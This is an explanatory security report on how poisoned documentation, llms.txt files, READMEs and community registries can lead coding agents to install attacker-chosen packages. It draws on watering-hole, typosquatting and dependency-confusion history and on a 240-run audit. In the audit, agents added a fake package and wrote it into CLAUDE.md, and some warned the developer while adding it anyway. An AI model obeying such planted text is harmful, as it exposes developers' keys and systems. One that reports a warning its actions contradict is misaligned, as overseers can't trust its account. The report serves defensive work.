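# Poisoned Reference Pages: Protecting AI Agents That Rely on Trusted Documentation, Wikis and Package Pages

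## How agents read reference pages, and what a poisoned page can do

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools such as a browser, a file editor or a command line. Agents that write software often open a library's documentation to get a function call right, a README (the introductory file of a software project) to set up the project, or a package page to find the current version. A reference page is a page like these, or a wiki article, that an agent consults for guidance. A poisoned page is a reference page whose text leads an agent to act for an attacker. The attacker may have altered a genuine page, added text to one that accepts contributions, or published an imitation.

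People have long copied bad commands from web pages, but agents run a command sooner after reading it. A developer about to run a command may notice an unfamiliar web address or a misspelled name. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) argue in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that this brief, incidental check is what has kept software installation survivable, and that agents remove it.

### The parts of an agent

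Bagmar and Saraf treat every coding agent as a pair of model and harness. The model chooses the next step, and the harness is the software that runs the model's tools and decides which actions need approval. Claude Code (from the AI company Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor all supply harnesses. The same model caught an attack in one harness and installed the package in another, so a claim about a model's safety means little unless it specifies the harness.

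The model chooses each step based on its context, which is all the text it has at that moment. The context includes the developer's request, the harness's instructions, project files, the output of earlier commands, and whatever the agent has read on the web. The harness carries out the chosen step and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses again. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* points out that this loop will probably run differently each time, so nobody can confidently predict what the agent will do after reading a given piece of text.

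### From page to action

Suppose a developer who runs an online shop asks an agent to add card payments with Stripe, which writes some of its documentation for agents. The harness in this example is Claude Code; others differ in the details.

An instruction file is a project file that an agent reads as standing guidance when it starts work, before the developer types anything. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md files from the folder where it starts and from every folder above, and it can read AGENTS.md files, an open format with the same purpose. According to the AGENTS.md website, over 60,000 open-source projects use the format, and an agent will try to run any test commands in the file. Anthropic describes the contents of instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", which means that a rule in one influences the model but doesn't bind it.

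Then the agent searches. The search tool returns titles and addresses, so the agent has to fetch a page to read it. According to Anthropic, the main model doesn't receive the full text of most pages. It sends a question to a separate model call, which reads the page and returns an answer. This step may filter out some poison, since an instruction unrelated to the question could drop out of the answer. A wrong package name would probably get through, because it answers the agent's question. An agent with a command line can often download the whole page anyway. As of March 2026, Codex by default searched an index of web results that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, but OpenAI still advised users to treat the results as untrusted.

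Agents can also get the same documentation by other routes. Stripe serves a plain-text copy of a page to anyone who adds ".md" to its address. The company also runs an MCP server, a program that gives agents data or tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Stripe says agents can use the server to call its payment interface and search its documentation and support articles. A defender who checks only the ordinary web page can therefore miss poisoned text that reaches an agent by these other routes.

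Once Stripe's *Build a custom checkout page* is in its context, the agent follows the page's explanation to write the shop's server code and runs the page's install command, `npm install --save stripe`. npm is a package registry, a public store that supplies software packages by name; PyPI is its counterpart for Python. The command contains no web address or proof of authorship, so whoever controls the name "stripe" on npm controls what code the agent downloads.

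Agents of this kind run commands with the same permissions as the signed-in user, and installing a package can itself run code. Python's usual installer may execute a script from the package before any program has used it. A bad package can then read whatever the developer can read. In this task, that probably includes the shop's secret Stripe key, since the server needs a key to create a payment session.

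The harness stands between the model's choice and the running command. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer sees the command and a short description, and can choose to approve similar commands from then on without being asked again. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode, where a classifier (a program that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable) makes most of these approval decisions instead. A developer who does look at an ordinary install command can't tell from it whether the package name came from Stripe or from someone who edited a page last night. Bagmar and Saraf examined four harnesses and found no automatic check of package names, versions or sources in any of them. All four relied on the model's reasoning or on a person looking.

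### The llms.txt convention

An llms.txt file is a text file on a website that describes the site and its pages for AI models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed the convention in September 2024 and revised it in August 2026. *The /llms.txt file, v2* (Howard, 2024) places the file at the root of a site or at any path within it, and the file covers the pages under that path. Only a title is compulsory. A summary, free text and lists of links with short notes may follow, in that order. By convention, a section headed "Optional" holds material that an agent can skip. The agent is supposed to read this short file first and fetch only the linked pages it needs.

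Anyone who can publish at a path can provide such a file, and its links may point to other sites. Howard's own example, the file for the FastHTML web library, links to a reference page in another project's code repository. An agent that starts from a trusted site can therefore take guidance from a page that the site's owner doesn't control.

An llms.txt file is easy to confuse with robots.txt, in which sites state what automated visitors may access. *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), by the web archiving organisation Common Crawl, stresses that llms.txt neither grants nor blocks access. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files. About two thirds came from templates, and two templates from the site builder Wix accounted for 30.5% of the total, so a few companies determine what most of the files contain. A keyword search for planted instructions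 flagged ten files at the highest severity. Four of them did contain planted instructions, including a joke and a security researcher's labelled test. Common Crawl calls its counts lower bounds, and a keyword search is unlikely to detect a wrong package name.

*We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) used traffic data from the search-marketing company Ahrefs and found that 97% of about 38,000 llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. Claude Code was among the AI tools that requested the rest most often. No AI bot requested a file that didn't exist, so Linehan concludes that AI tools fetch llms.txt when a link, an index or a user's instruction points them to it. An attacker who poisoned a random site's llms.txt file would reach almost nobody. Files for popular developer documentation may well get more requests, but Linehan did not measure them separately.

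### Text that informs and text that directs

It is hard to separate information from instructions in the documentation an agent reads. "Install the library with this command" describes Stripe's library and is also an instruction that the developer wants the agent to follow.

Honest publishers have blurred the line further by addressing agents directly. Stripe's checkout guide tells "Coding agents" to install the company's command-line tool and create a test environment with working keys. Its llms.txt file has a section of instructions for language models, listing what they should prefer and what they must never recommend. The file opens by advising them to look up the current version of a package rather than rely on memory. This is sensible because models do remember old versions, but it also steers the agent towards whatever release is newest that day. Even *Fooling AI Agents*, an analysis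 of planted web instructions by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 threat research team, begins by asking AI agents not to obey the commands it reproduces. A filter that removed every sentence addressed to an agent would also remove much legitimate guidance.

Reference text can also gain influence when a tool copies it into an agent's instructions. Stripe's `projects llm-context` command generates an AGENTS.md file that includes documentation from service providers. Documentation the agent might have looked up once then becomes standing guidance for every session in that project. If the documentation was bad when the developer ran the command, fixing the original page won't fix the copy.

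### Indirect prompt injection and watering-hole attacks

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent treats them as its own. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), being able to place content somewhere in the agent's information environment is enough. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5-Codex lists documentation and search results, along with websites, as possible carriers.

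In a watering-hole attack, an older technique, the attacker compromises a site that the intended victims are known to visit and waits for them. NVIDIA applied the term to coding agents in 2025. Many of the older attacks exploited a flaw in the visitor's browser, so up-to-date software gave some protection. A poisoned reference page may work with text alone, in which case there is no browser flaw to patch.

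Reference pages suit this strategy well because many agents read the same page. Unit 42 notes that a single malicious page can influence models across multiple users or systems. The same agent may also read a page more than once. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, so the agent keeps only its saved notes from earlier sessions and may fetch the page again. An attacker who controls the page for one afternoon can catch the agents that visit during that time, including those that read a clean version in the morning.

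Following the page is also part of the agent's task. A visitor to a news site has no reason to run a command that appears there, but an agent that refused every install command in documentation would be useless for adding a payment library. This makes defence awkward, because the attacker exploits largely the same behaviour that the developer wants.

### Three ways a page can mislead

A page may contain an explicit instruction to do something outside the developer's request. This is the simplest form of indirect prompt injection, and it at least leaves evidence on the page, such as a sentence that doesn't belong in a payment guide.

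A page may also give normal guidance with one detail wrong, such as the package's name, source or version. Bagmar and Saraf model an attacker who edits only a project's documentation and puts no malicious code in the project. They argue that a secure installation requires a trusted source, a package name that matches what the developer needs, and a version with no known unpatched vulnerability. A small edit can break any of these conditions without adding a sentence that looks out of place. A page can also be unsafe without an attacker editing it. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) relays a scan of large companies' own sites in which 120 of 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The samples and methods differ too much to compare this result directly with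 Common Crawl's four genuine injections, but wrong names deserve as much attention as planted commands.

A page may also state a falsehood. Stripe's guide warns that with delayed payment methods, a completed checkout doesn't mean the payment has gone through. If a page said it did, the agent might write shop software that ships goods before the money arrives. Catching that mistake takes knowledge of payments, careful code review and good tests, as it would if a human programmer had trusted a bad textbook. The defences in the following sections deal with planted instructions and wrong names or sources, because both tend to lead to a command, an installation or a network request that a defender can check against a rule.

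### What a defender can control

The operator of the shop's agent has little control over what other people publish, but can control much of what happens after that. The operator first chooses which pages the agent may consult, which requires finding out who can change each page and whether the names on it belong to the people one assumes. The operator can then decide whether the agent reads the live page or a stored copy that someone has had time to inspect.

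The next control is pinning, which means allowing only one exact version of a page or package. It conflicts with advice to take the newest release. The last control is on the agent's actions. Anthropic recommends a hook, a check that the harness runs before it carries out a step, for anything that must not happen whatever the model decides. Bagmar and Saraf built a hook that examines a package's name, source and version before any of its code runs. Such a check still works after a poisoned page has got past every earlier control. It matters more when an agent readily follows poisoned pages, which the operator has to test.

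## What earlier watering-hole and typosquatting attacks showed

Attackers used trusted websites and familiar package names against people long before agents installed software. For many of these attacks, investigators worked out whom they reached, how long they ran and how someone noticed them.

### The attack that gave watering holes their name

The term "watering hole attack" dates from July 2012 and compares the attacker to a lion that waits for prey to come and drink. Gragido (2012), in *Lions at the Watering Hole*, described an attack that the security company RSA had found during routine research. The attackers had broken into legitimate websites, mostly serving Massachusetts and Washington, DC, because they expected people from certain organisations to visit them.

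Krebs on Security (2012) identified several of the sites, including those of a Massachusetts bank, a county government in Maryland and the National Democratic Institute. Each one silently redirected visitors' browsers to a Toronto curling website, which tried to install malware through flaws in Microsoft software or Java. The malware could switch on a computer's camera and microphone.

The first burst of break-ins began on 9 July and lasted two days, according to a report archived by Vulners. The second ran from 16 to 18 July and ended when an administrator of the curling site took the server down. RSA first estimated that the campaign had drawn in about 32,000 computers from over 4,000 organisations. In its fuller September report, RSA kept the number of computers but lowered the number of organisations to 731. It found that 3,934 of the computers, about 12%, had downloaded the attack files,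 which it took as a sign of a successful break-in.

### The forum that reached Apple and Facebook

Six months later, attackers used a forum for iPhone developers, iPhoneDevSDK, to get into much better defended companies. Facebook (2013) said a handful of its employees had picked up malware from a compromised website for mobile developers. Their laptops were fully patched and had up-to-date antivirus software, but the attack used a flaw in Java that Oracle, its owner, didn't yet know about. Apple also reported a small number of infected Macs and no evidence that data had left the company. *Apple hit by hackers* (Finkle and Menn, 2013) cites an unnamed person briefed on the investigation who put the number of infected companies in the hundreds. Apple declined to give a figure.

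The attackers apparently took over a single administrator account and used it to add code to the forum's design template, according to a statement from the forum's administrator printed in BuzzFeed News' *The Innocent-Looking Site That Helped Hack Apple And Facebook*. Threatpost reports that the researcher Eric Romang estimated the attack started around 22 January 2013, but an archived copy of the forum from 15 January already carried a browser warning about malware. The administrator believed that the attacker ended it on 30 January, which would mean it lasted between one and two weeks.

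Facebook discovered the attack when its security team spotted a suspicious domain in the company's DNS logs, which record the internet names its computers look up. In a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Facebook* (2013), the company describes how it traced the lookup to one laptop, found a malicious file there, and then searched the rest of the company for other infected machines. It got to the website only after that. The forum's operators learned about the attack from the press, about three weeks after it had ended.

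The people running the forum could easily have missed the attack while it was happening. The Security Ledger's *Many Watering Holes, Targets In Hacks That Netted Facebook, Twitter and Apple* reports that it hit only some of the forum's visitors. Ian Sefferman, the forum's co-founder, was not among them, and he didn't know how the attackers had chosen their targets. The same operation used at least two other sites for mobile developers and some sites unrelated to software. Its victims included car manufacturers, US government agencies and a candy maker. Facebook's security chief thought the victims were too varied for the attack to be aimed at one industry.

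### A bank regulator's website

In a later case, investigators did learn how the attackers selected their victims. According to an FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, hackers whom the FBI links to North Korea compromised the website of the Polish Financial Supervision Authority. The hackers probably expected banks to visit their regulator's website. The site checked each visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and infected only computers within chosen address ranges, many of which belonged to banks.

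Symantec's *Attackers target dozens of global banks with new malware* (2017) counted about 150 addresses on the list, belonging to 104 organisations in 31 countries. Visitors from other addresses could use the regulator's site without harm, so a security researcher checking it from home would most likely have found nothing wrong.

The trap was probably in place from 5 October 2016 to 2 February 2017, nearly four months. It came to light when a Polish bank found unknown malware on some of its workstations and shared the identifying details with other banks, several of which then found the same malware. BadCyber's *Several Polish banks hacked, information stolen by unknown attackers* lists the first signs as unusual network traffic and encrypted files nobody recognised. Since 26 October, about three months before anyone raised the alarm, computers at one Polish financial company had been contacting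 a domain used by the attackers.

The FBI found no sign that the hackers had moved any money. Some victims found large outgoing transfers of encrypted data but couldn't tell what they contained.

### Misspelled package names

Typosquatting means registering a name that is easily mistaken for a trusted one. Package registries usually let anyone claim an unused name, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) gives three ways a wrong name can end up in an install command: a typing mistake, a copied tutorial, or a name made up by a language model.

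Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, tested typosquatting for his bachelor's thesis. He uploaded just over 200 packages with misleading names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language). Each contained a harmless program that reported back to a university server. Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* reports 45,334 runs on 17,289 computers, with about half of the installations made with administrator rights. The number of computers is closer to a count of victims, though people usually quote the number of runs.

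The typosquatting experiment lasted longer than the two weeks reported by Bagmar and Saraf, whose tests of coding agents appeared in the previous section. Help Net Security dates it from early November 2015 to late January 2016, and *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) describes two phases totaling roughly two months.

Tschacher's program also printed a warning that the user had probably installed the wrong package, with a link to an explanation, but hardly anyone opened the link. Some installations may already have been unattended in 2016, since about a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could match to a hostname belonged to Amazon's cloud service.

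Edge notes that the wrong names people typed included shortened forms of real package names and the names of modules that already come with Python and don't need to be installed. A check that looks only for near-misses in spelling would let some of these through.

Tschacher found no evidence of criminals using typosquatting at the time, but they later adopted it. *A PyPI typosquatting campaign post mortem*, by the software security company Phylum, describes an attacker who registered about 900 names resembling those of forty popular Python packages to steal cryptocurrency. The campaign lasted two days and took about an hour of work. Phylum caught it while it was under way.

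Wrong package names can also spread without further effort from an attacker. In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf searched public code and found one misspelling of tqdm, a popular Python tool for progress bars, in over 960 requirements files. These files list the packages a project needs, and an installer can read them without anyone typing a name, so one person's typing error can reach everyone who sets up the project. The count includes copies of projects, so the number of separate mistakes is probably much lower.

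### Dependency confusion

A correctly spelled name can also lead to the wrong package. Many companies write packages for their own use and keep them in a private registry. Suppose the online shop from the previous section has an internal package called "shop-billing". Its developers set Python's installer to search both the private registry and PyPI, because they also need public packages.

The installer has no record that "shop-billing" should come from the private registry. In an attack called dependency confusion, a stranger publishes a package with that name on PyPI. The installer then finds two candidates and generally takes the one with the higher version number, and the stranger can choose any version number. The developers get the stranger's code even though they typed the correct name.

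The security researcher Alex Birsan made the problem widely known in 2021. He got his code to run inside Apple, Microsoft and other companies by publishing packages with the same names as their internal ones.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had the same problem in December 2022. Its preview builds needed a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. Someone put a different package called torchtriton on PyPI, and the installer installed that one instead. The malicious package collected SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and payment keys. People who installed the preview build on Linux between 25 and 30 December were exposed. PyTorch's maintainers learned of the malicious package on 30 December.

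The risky setup looks normal, which makes it awkward for people who run agents. Bagmar and Saraf estimate that the option for adding a second registry appears in over 5,500 README files and 6,900 requirements files. Most of these uses are presumably honest. PyTorch's instructions for installing on graphics cards point to a separate registry, and over 10,000 requirements files include that registry's address. An agent that refused to use any second registry would fail at a lot of legitimate work, and a person reviewing the command would see nothing unusual.

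The remedy is to tell the installer which source each package must come from, or to pin the exact file by its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), since reading the name more carefully won't help.

### Documentation and answers as a lure

In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, using a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) labelled "docs: readme", which suggested a harmless edit to the project's introduction. According to Bagmar and Saraf, the attacker used the pull request to abuse the project's automated workflow on GitHub and publish official releases that contained a cryptocurrency miner. The package had about 8.9 million downloads a month.

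This case is a weaker precedent for poisoned documentation than it first appears, because the victims didn't have to read the README. They installed the intended package, under its correct name, from the correct registry, but the release itself was compromised. The case is better evidence about how projects handle proposed changes. Bagmar and Saraf argue that projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically and that automated systems may act on them before anyone has reviewed them. A project that reviews code carefully but accepts README edits without review may still give attackers a way in.

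A 2024 case on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is much closer to a poisoned page. Someone posted answers there that recommended a malicious package. The attack depended on a reader looking for help, finding one of these answers and running the suggested command. The attacker didn't need to break into the site, because it publishes answers from strangers. An agent that receives only a summary of such an answer may miss its votes, any objections underneath and the age of the account, which a person reading the page can see.

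Edge more or less anticipated this in 2016, saying that even if registries limited misleading names, attackers might trick users into installing packages with any name.

### What carries over to agents

In nearly all of these cases, the victims trusted a legitimate source. iPhoneDevSDK was a real developer forum, and the banks were visiting their actual regulator's website, so a list of approved websites would have included both. Restricting an agent to well-known documentation has the same limitation. It keeps out obscure sites but doesn't protect the agent when an approved site is compromised.

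Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. A reader who installs a package because a documentation page recommends it also trusts other packages and their maintainers, usually without realising it.

Selective attacks make it hard to check a page by looking at it. Sefferman visited his own forum and wasn't attacked. In the Polish case, the attackers chose victims by network address, so a bank employee who went back to the regulator's site from the office would have met the same attack. If a website shows different text to agents than to people, the operator could open the same address from the same office as the agent and still not see what the agent read.

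Many of the attacks were also short. The two bursts in the 2012 campaign lasted a few days each, the false torchtriton caught people for about five days, and Phylum's attacker finished in two. Someone who reviewed an agent's documentation once a month could easily miss all of these. The Polish attack lasted much longer, perhaps because so few visitors could have noticed it. An operator therefore can't assume a page is safe just because it has been up for weeks without complaints.

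Facebook and the Polish banks each discovered the attack on them through its effects on their own machines. By the time Facebook published its statement, on 15 February 2013, the forum had apparently been clean for two weeks. An agent's operator in the same position would need a record of what the agent read and when, since the live page might no longer show anything wrong. A log of the domains the agent's computer contacted would also help, as Facebook's investigation started from a log of this kind.

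### Where agents differ from people

The attackers in 2012 and 2013 needed a flaw in their victims' software. Attackers have to buy such flaws or work to find them. One in Java was on sale for $5,000 in January 2013, according to The Next Web. Flaws also stop being useful once they are fixed, as Oracle did on 1 February with the one used against Facebook. The 2012 attack worked only on Windows computers with a certain browser, which is probably part of the reason most visitors escaped.

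Poisoned text is easy to write and may work on any operating system, but it can fail after the page loads in two ways that the 2013 attack on Facebook employees could not. The agent may choose not to run the command, and the harness can block the command if the agent tries. In 2013, the code ran as soon as the page loaded, without the employees having to decide anything.

It is harder to estimate how much protection is lost when agents install packages without a person first glancing at the command. Tschacher's experiment suggests that people often miss their typing errors, but he could count only those who went ahead with the install, so nobody knows how many noticed the error and corrected it. A glance would not have helped in the watering-hole attacks, because there was no command to check.

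Agents may be better than people at spotting misspellings. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, they corrected obvious misspellings in almost every run, but they installed from untrusted sources nearly as often. If that pattern holds, letting agents install packages reduces the danger Tschacher studied but leaves the one Birsan studied largely in place. People might not be much better at noticing untrusted sources, because a second registry looks ordinary.

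Agents also read what commands print, which Tschacher's victims mostly didn't. His warning would have entered an agent's context, and the agent might well have reported the mistake. But the package's code would already have run by then, so Bagmar and Saraf don't count such a late warning as catching the attack.

Agents also tend to fail together. Copies of the same model in the same harness are much more alike than people, who make different typing errors on different days and some of whom are naturally suspicious. For most of their scenarios, Bagmar and Saraf ran each combination of model and harness ten times, and in 56 of 72 cases all ten runs ended the same way. An agent's steps may vary from run to run, as NVIDIA warns, but the outcome often doesn't. A company that runs a hundred identical agents can't count on one of them to notice an attack that the others miss.

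## Finding out who can change the pages an agent reads

An operator can begin by listing the sources an agent has read and working out who can change each one. This list is much shorter than one of everything the agent could reach, and it shows where a stranger's edit could lead the agent to run a command on the operator's computers.

### Listing the sources

Most harnesses keep a transcript of each session, including the tools the model used and the addresses it opened. A few weeks of transcripts from ordinary work should show most of the sources that matter. Web fetches are the easiest to find, but the operator should also look for requests to MCP servers, command-line downloads, and files the agent opened in the project or in installed packages. Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026), a security company's advice on a flaw in one documentation service, recommends listing every MCP server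 that developers have connected to their tools.

A transcript may not show every page an agent reads. If the agent runs a script that downloads a page, the transcript may show only the script's name. DNS logs, which Facebook used to find its infected laptop in 2013, can at least show the domain.

The next step is to sort the addresses by who controls the text. Domain names don't reliably show this. Many unrelated people publish READMEs on github.com, so each project needs its own line. Stripe's checkout guide may appear in the log as a web page, a plain-text copy and an answer from an MCP server. These can share one line if Stripe runs them all. If someone else runs the MCP server, that person can change what the agent reads and needs a separate line.

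### Four questions for each source

For each line, the operator records who can write to the source. This includes employees, outside contributors whose changes get accepted, and any company that hosts or copies the text.

The operator then records who reviews changes, and whether they review them before or after publication. A written policy is weak evidence of how review works in practice. Where the history is public, the operator can learn more from the last twenty accepted changes by checking how long each one waited for acceptance and whether anyone except its author approved it.

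It also matters who would notice a bad change. A bad change to a page that thousands of developers read every day is more likely to draw a complaint than one to a file that only agents open. People who notice a problem also need somewhere to report it.

Finally, the operator records what the agent may do after reading each source. Harnesses generally apply the same permissions whatever the agent has just read, so at first the operator will often have to write on every line that the agent may run commands as the developer. The last column of this table gives limits that the operator of the online shop might set instead.

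| Source | Who can write to it | Who reviews a change | Who would notice | What the agent may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation (Stripe's checkout guide) | Stripe's staff, and any company that hosts the site | Stripe, under rules outsiders can't see | Stripe's staff and many developers | Write code and install packages the shop already uses |
| Wiki (a Wikipedia article) | Almost anyone | Volunteers, mostly after publication | Editors who follow the article | Use facts from it, but run no commands |
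| README (a small library on GitHub) | The maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | The maintainers, sometimes only the author of the change | Perhaps nobody else | Suggest an install command for a person to approve |
| Documentation registry (Context Hub) | Anyone whose contribution the maintainers accept | The maintainers | Users who read the files themselves | Write code for review, but add no packages and leave instruction files alone |

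READMEs need extra care because they often exist in two places. The GitHub copy changes as soon as a maintainer accepts an edit. The PyPI or npm copy comes from whoever published the release and normally stays the same until the next one. Different people may control the two copies, and an agent may read either.

The operator can do little about the first three answers except choose a different source. The last answer depends on settings the operator can change, and the first ones to tighten are those for sources with many writers and little review.

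### Official sites on a shared host

The company named at the top of an official documentation page often doesn't run the server behind it, so the page may be less safe than its place in the table suggests. Mintlify, for example, publishes documentation for many companies. Its customers in late 2025 included X, Vercel, Cursor and Discord, according to *How we pwned X (Twitter), Vercel, Cursor, Discord, and hundreds of companies* (hackermondev, 2025), whose author was one of three researchers who found serious flaws in the platform.

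Discord announced its move to Mintlify on 7 November 2025. Two days later, the student got Discord's domain to deliver a file he had uploaded to his own Mintlify site. In its public record of the flaw, GCVE (2025) confirms that any customer's files could appear on any other customer's documentation site. Such a file could contain a script that ran in a visitor's browser and stole their login.

Mintlify's co-founder Wang (2025) says the company heard about the flaw on 12 November and released its main fix 45 minutes later. The researchers found a way around that fix on 14 November, and Mintlify closed it within 90 minutes. Wang reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Discord took all its developer documentation offline for two hours and then went back to its old platform.

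The two accounts disagree about how many customers were in danger. hackermondev says almost all of them were, while Wang says the most at risk were those whose documentation shared a domain with an application that people log in to. Both are describing the risk of stolen logins, but someone who runs agents is worried about changes to the pages those agents read.

Wang also lists a flaw that let one customer's domain return another customer's plain-text pages and MCP data. He treats it as less serious because plain text can't run in a browser. The student had found the plain-text part first and moved on for the same reason. But agents read plain text, so an operator who let an agent trust everything on Discord's domain would have been trusting text from every other Mintlify customer. A familiar domain is therefore weak evidence of who wrote the text. The flaw was still less dangerous than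 an edited page, because it didn't alter Discord's own pages and something would have had to lead the agent to the wrong address.

Another flaw let outsiders run code on the servers that prepared the pages. Mintlify replaced the affected internal credentials and searched all the pages it hosted for malicious code. Wang doesn't say whether an intruder could have used this flaw to rewrite other customers' documentation, which could have poisoned the official pages of many companies at once.

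Attackers can also compromise the tools that documentation writers use. In a separate incident, Mintlify reported that its command-line packages had pulled in dependencies compromised in an attack on other software. An attacker who controls a writer's computer can probably edit whatever that writer can edit.

The operator can often identify the host from a credit at the foot of the page or from the domain's DNS record, and should then add the host to the list of people who can write to the source. Sources can change hosts, as Discord did with a single announcement, so it is worth checking again from time to time. Several sources may depend on the same company. For example, Context7, a documentation registry, publishes its own security pages on Mintlify.

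### What review means on a large wiki

Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and every edit stays in a public history. Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on volunteers to correct the bad ones afterwards. Some volunteers watch a live list of recent changes, others follow particular articles, and automated programs undo obvious vandalism, often within minutes. But a changed version number or web address doesn't look like vandalism, so catching it takes an editor who knows the subject and happens to be looking.

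Administrators can restrict who can edit articles that attract trouble. On the English Wikipedia, the most common restriction shuts out editors whose accounts are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. A stricter one requires an account to be at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits. These rules stop casual vandals, but someone with an old account may still have bad intentions.

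A restriction called pending changes is more useful to someone who runs agents. It holds back an edit by a new or unregistered user until an experienced editor accepts it, and readers who haven't logged in see the last accepted version. Agents usually read without logging in, so they should get that version, though an agent that requests the article's raw text may receive the newest edit. The German Wikipedia reviews nearly all its articles in roughly this way, but the English one reviews only a few, so the inventory may need a separate line for each language.

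Wikipedia seldom tells readers to install anything, so an agent loses little if its operator forbids it to run commands found there. Wikis about software are a harder case because their articles routinely include install commands. Many of them run the same software as Wikipedia but don't have its volunteers to check edits.

### Context Hub, from contributor to agent

A documentation registry collects documentation from many contributors and serves it to agents. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and Rohit Prsad started Context Hub, an open-source registry meant to keep agents from writing outdated code. Ng's *Context for Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example. When he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to call a recent OpenAI model, it wrote code for an old interface, although OpenAI had offered the newer one for a year. Context Hub had over 10,600 stars on GitHub by 20 March 2026, and its README invites anyone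 to contribute.

That month, Mickey Shmueli, who develops a competing tool called LAP, tested what would happen if someone contributed a poisoned document. He published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*.

Someone submits a document to Context Hub as a text file in a pull request, and a maintainer merges it. A build program then adds the document to the registry and copies it to the servers that agents fetch from. When an agent asks for the document, Context Hub's MCP server puts the text into the agent's context unchanged.

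According to an unofficial copy of Context Hub's *Content Guide* from April 2026, the build program checks the required fields at the top of each file and copies the content across. It doesn't look for anything malicious. One required field is the document's trust level, which can be "official", "maintainer" or "community". The contributor fills it in, so a document marked "official" may come from anyone. Shmueli recommends that Context Hub require proof that the contributor controls the company's domain.

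That leaves the maintainers as the only real check, and their reviews may be brief. Shmueli found that documentation was often merged within hours and that some core team members merged their own changes almost immediately. Three pull requests that would have improved security were still waiting for a first review. A Context Hub contribution guide, in a copy from the same unofficial source, calls for clear structure, working examples and up-to-date versions but doesn't mention a security check on documents.

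Agents can also add to the pages they read. Context Hub lets an agent save a note about a document and shows it whenever the agent fetches that document again. Shmueli describes these as notes for other agents, but according to the README they are local, and Ng says sharing between agents is planned. For now, a bad note should stay on one machine. If Context Hub introduces sharing, every participating agent will belong in the "who can write" column.

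### What the agents did with a poisoned document

Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one for Stripe's checkout page and one for Plaid Link, a service for connecting bank accounts. Each guide presented a nonexistent package as a normal part of the setup and included an instruction for the agent to record it in the project's CLAUDE.md file.

He then had Claude Code carry out each task in an isolated environment with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are Anthropic's small, medium and large models. He used four effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. He ran each combination of task, model and effort level ten times, for a total of 240 runs. After every run, a script searched the project's list of required packages, its Python code and its CLAUDE.md file for the fake name.

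| Model and task | Added the fake package to the project | Added it to CLAUDE.md | Warned the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

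Haiku added the fake package in all 80 runs and never mentioned a problem. Sonnet did better, but in some runs it warned the developer about the package and added it anyway. A developer who read the warning might reasonably assume the agent had left the package out, so an operator has to check the files as well as the agent's reply.

Opus never added the package to the code or the list of requirements, so it would have had a perfect score if Shmueli had checked only those files. But on the Stripe task, it wrote the package into CLAUDE.md in 15 of 40 runs. Agents treat that file as standing guidance, and the next agent to open the project may be running Haiku. Everyone who copies the project also gets the altered file, so removing the poisoned guide isn't enough to repair the damage.

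More reasoning seems to have helped Sonnet, which added the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. But Opus changed the instruction file on the Stripe task more often at the higher levels, in 10 of 20 runs compared with 5 of 20 at the lower ones. With so few runs at each level, these differences may be partly due to chance, but they are no evidence that a higher effort setting protects instruction files.

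Opus was also more suspicious on the Plaid task. Shmueli suggests that Stripe's larger collection of related packages made the fake one more believable. The two guides differed in other ways, as he acknowledges, so this explanation is a guess.

### How far the audit can be trusted

Shmueli had a professional, and possibly commercial, reason to find fault. LAP builds its documentation from companies' official specifications and accepts no community contributions, so an attack through such contributions makes LAP look good. He discloses this and published transcripts of the runs for others to check. The counts came from an exact text search, which left little room for interpretation.

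He made at least one doubtful claim about the project, that Context Hub had no security policy file. An index of open-source software lists one in its copy of Context Hub's details, made on 20 March, the first day of the audit.

The test also skipped maintainer review. To avoid exposing real users, Shmueli served the guides from a local disk through Context Hub's normal tool, so the agent saw what it would have seen with the live registry. The 240 runs therefore measure what agents do with a poisoned document, but not how often one would get past a maintainer.

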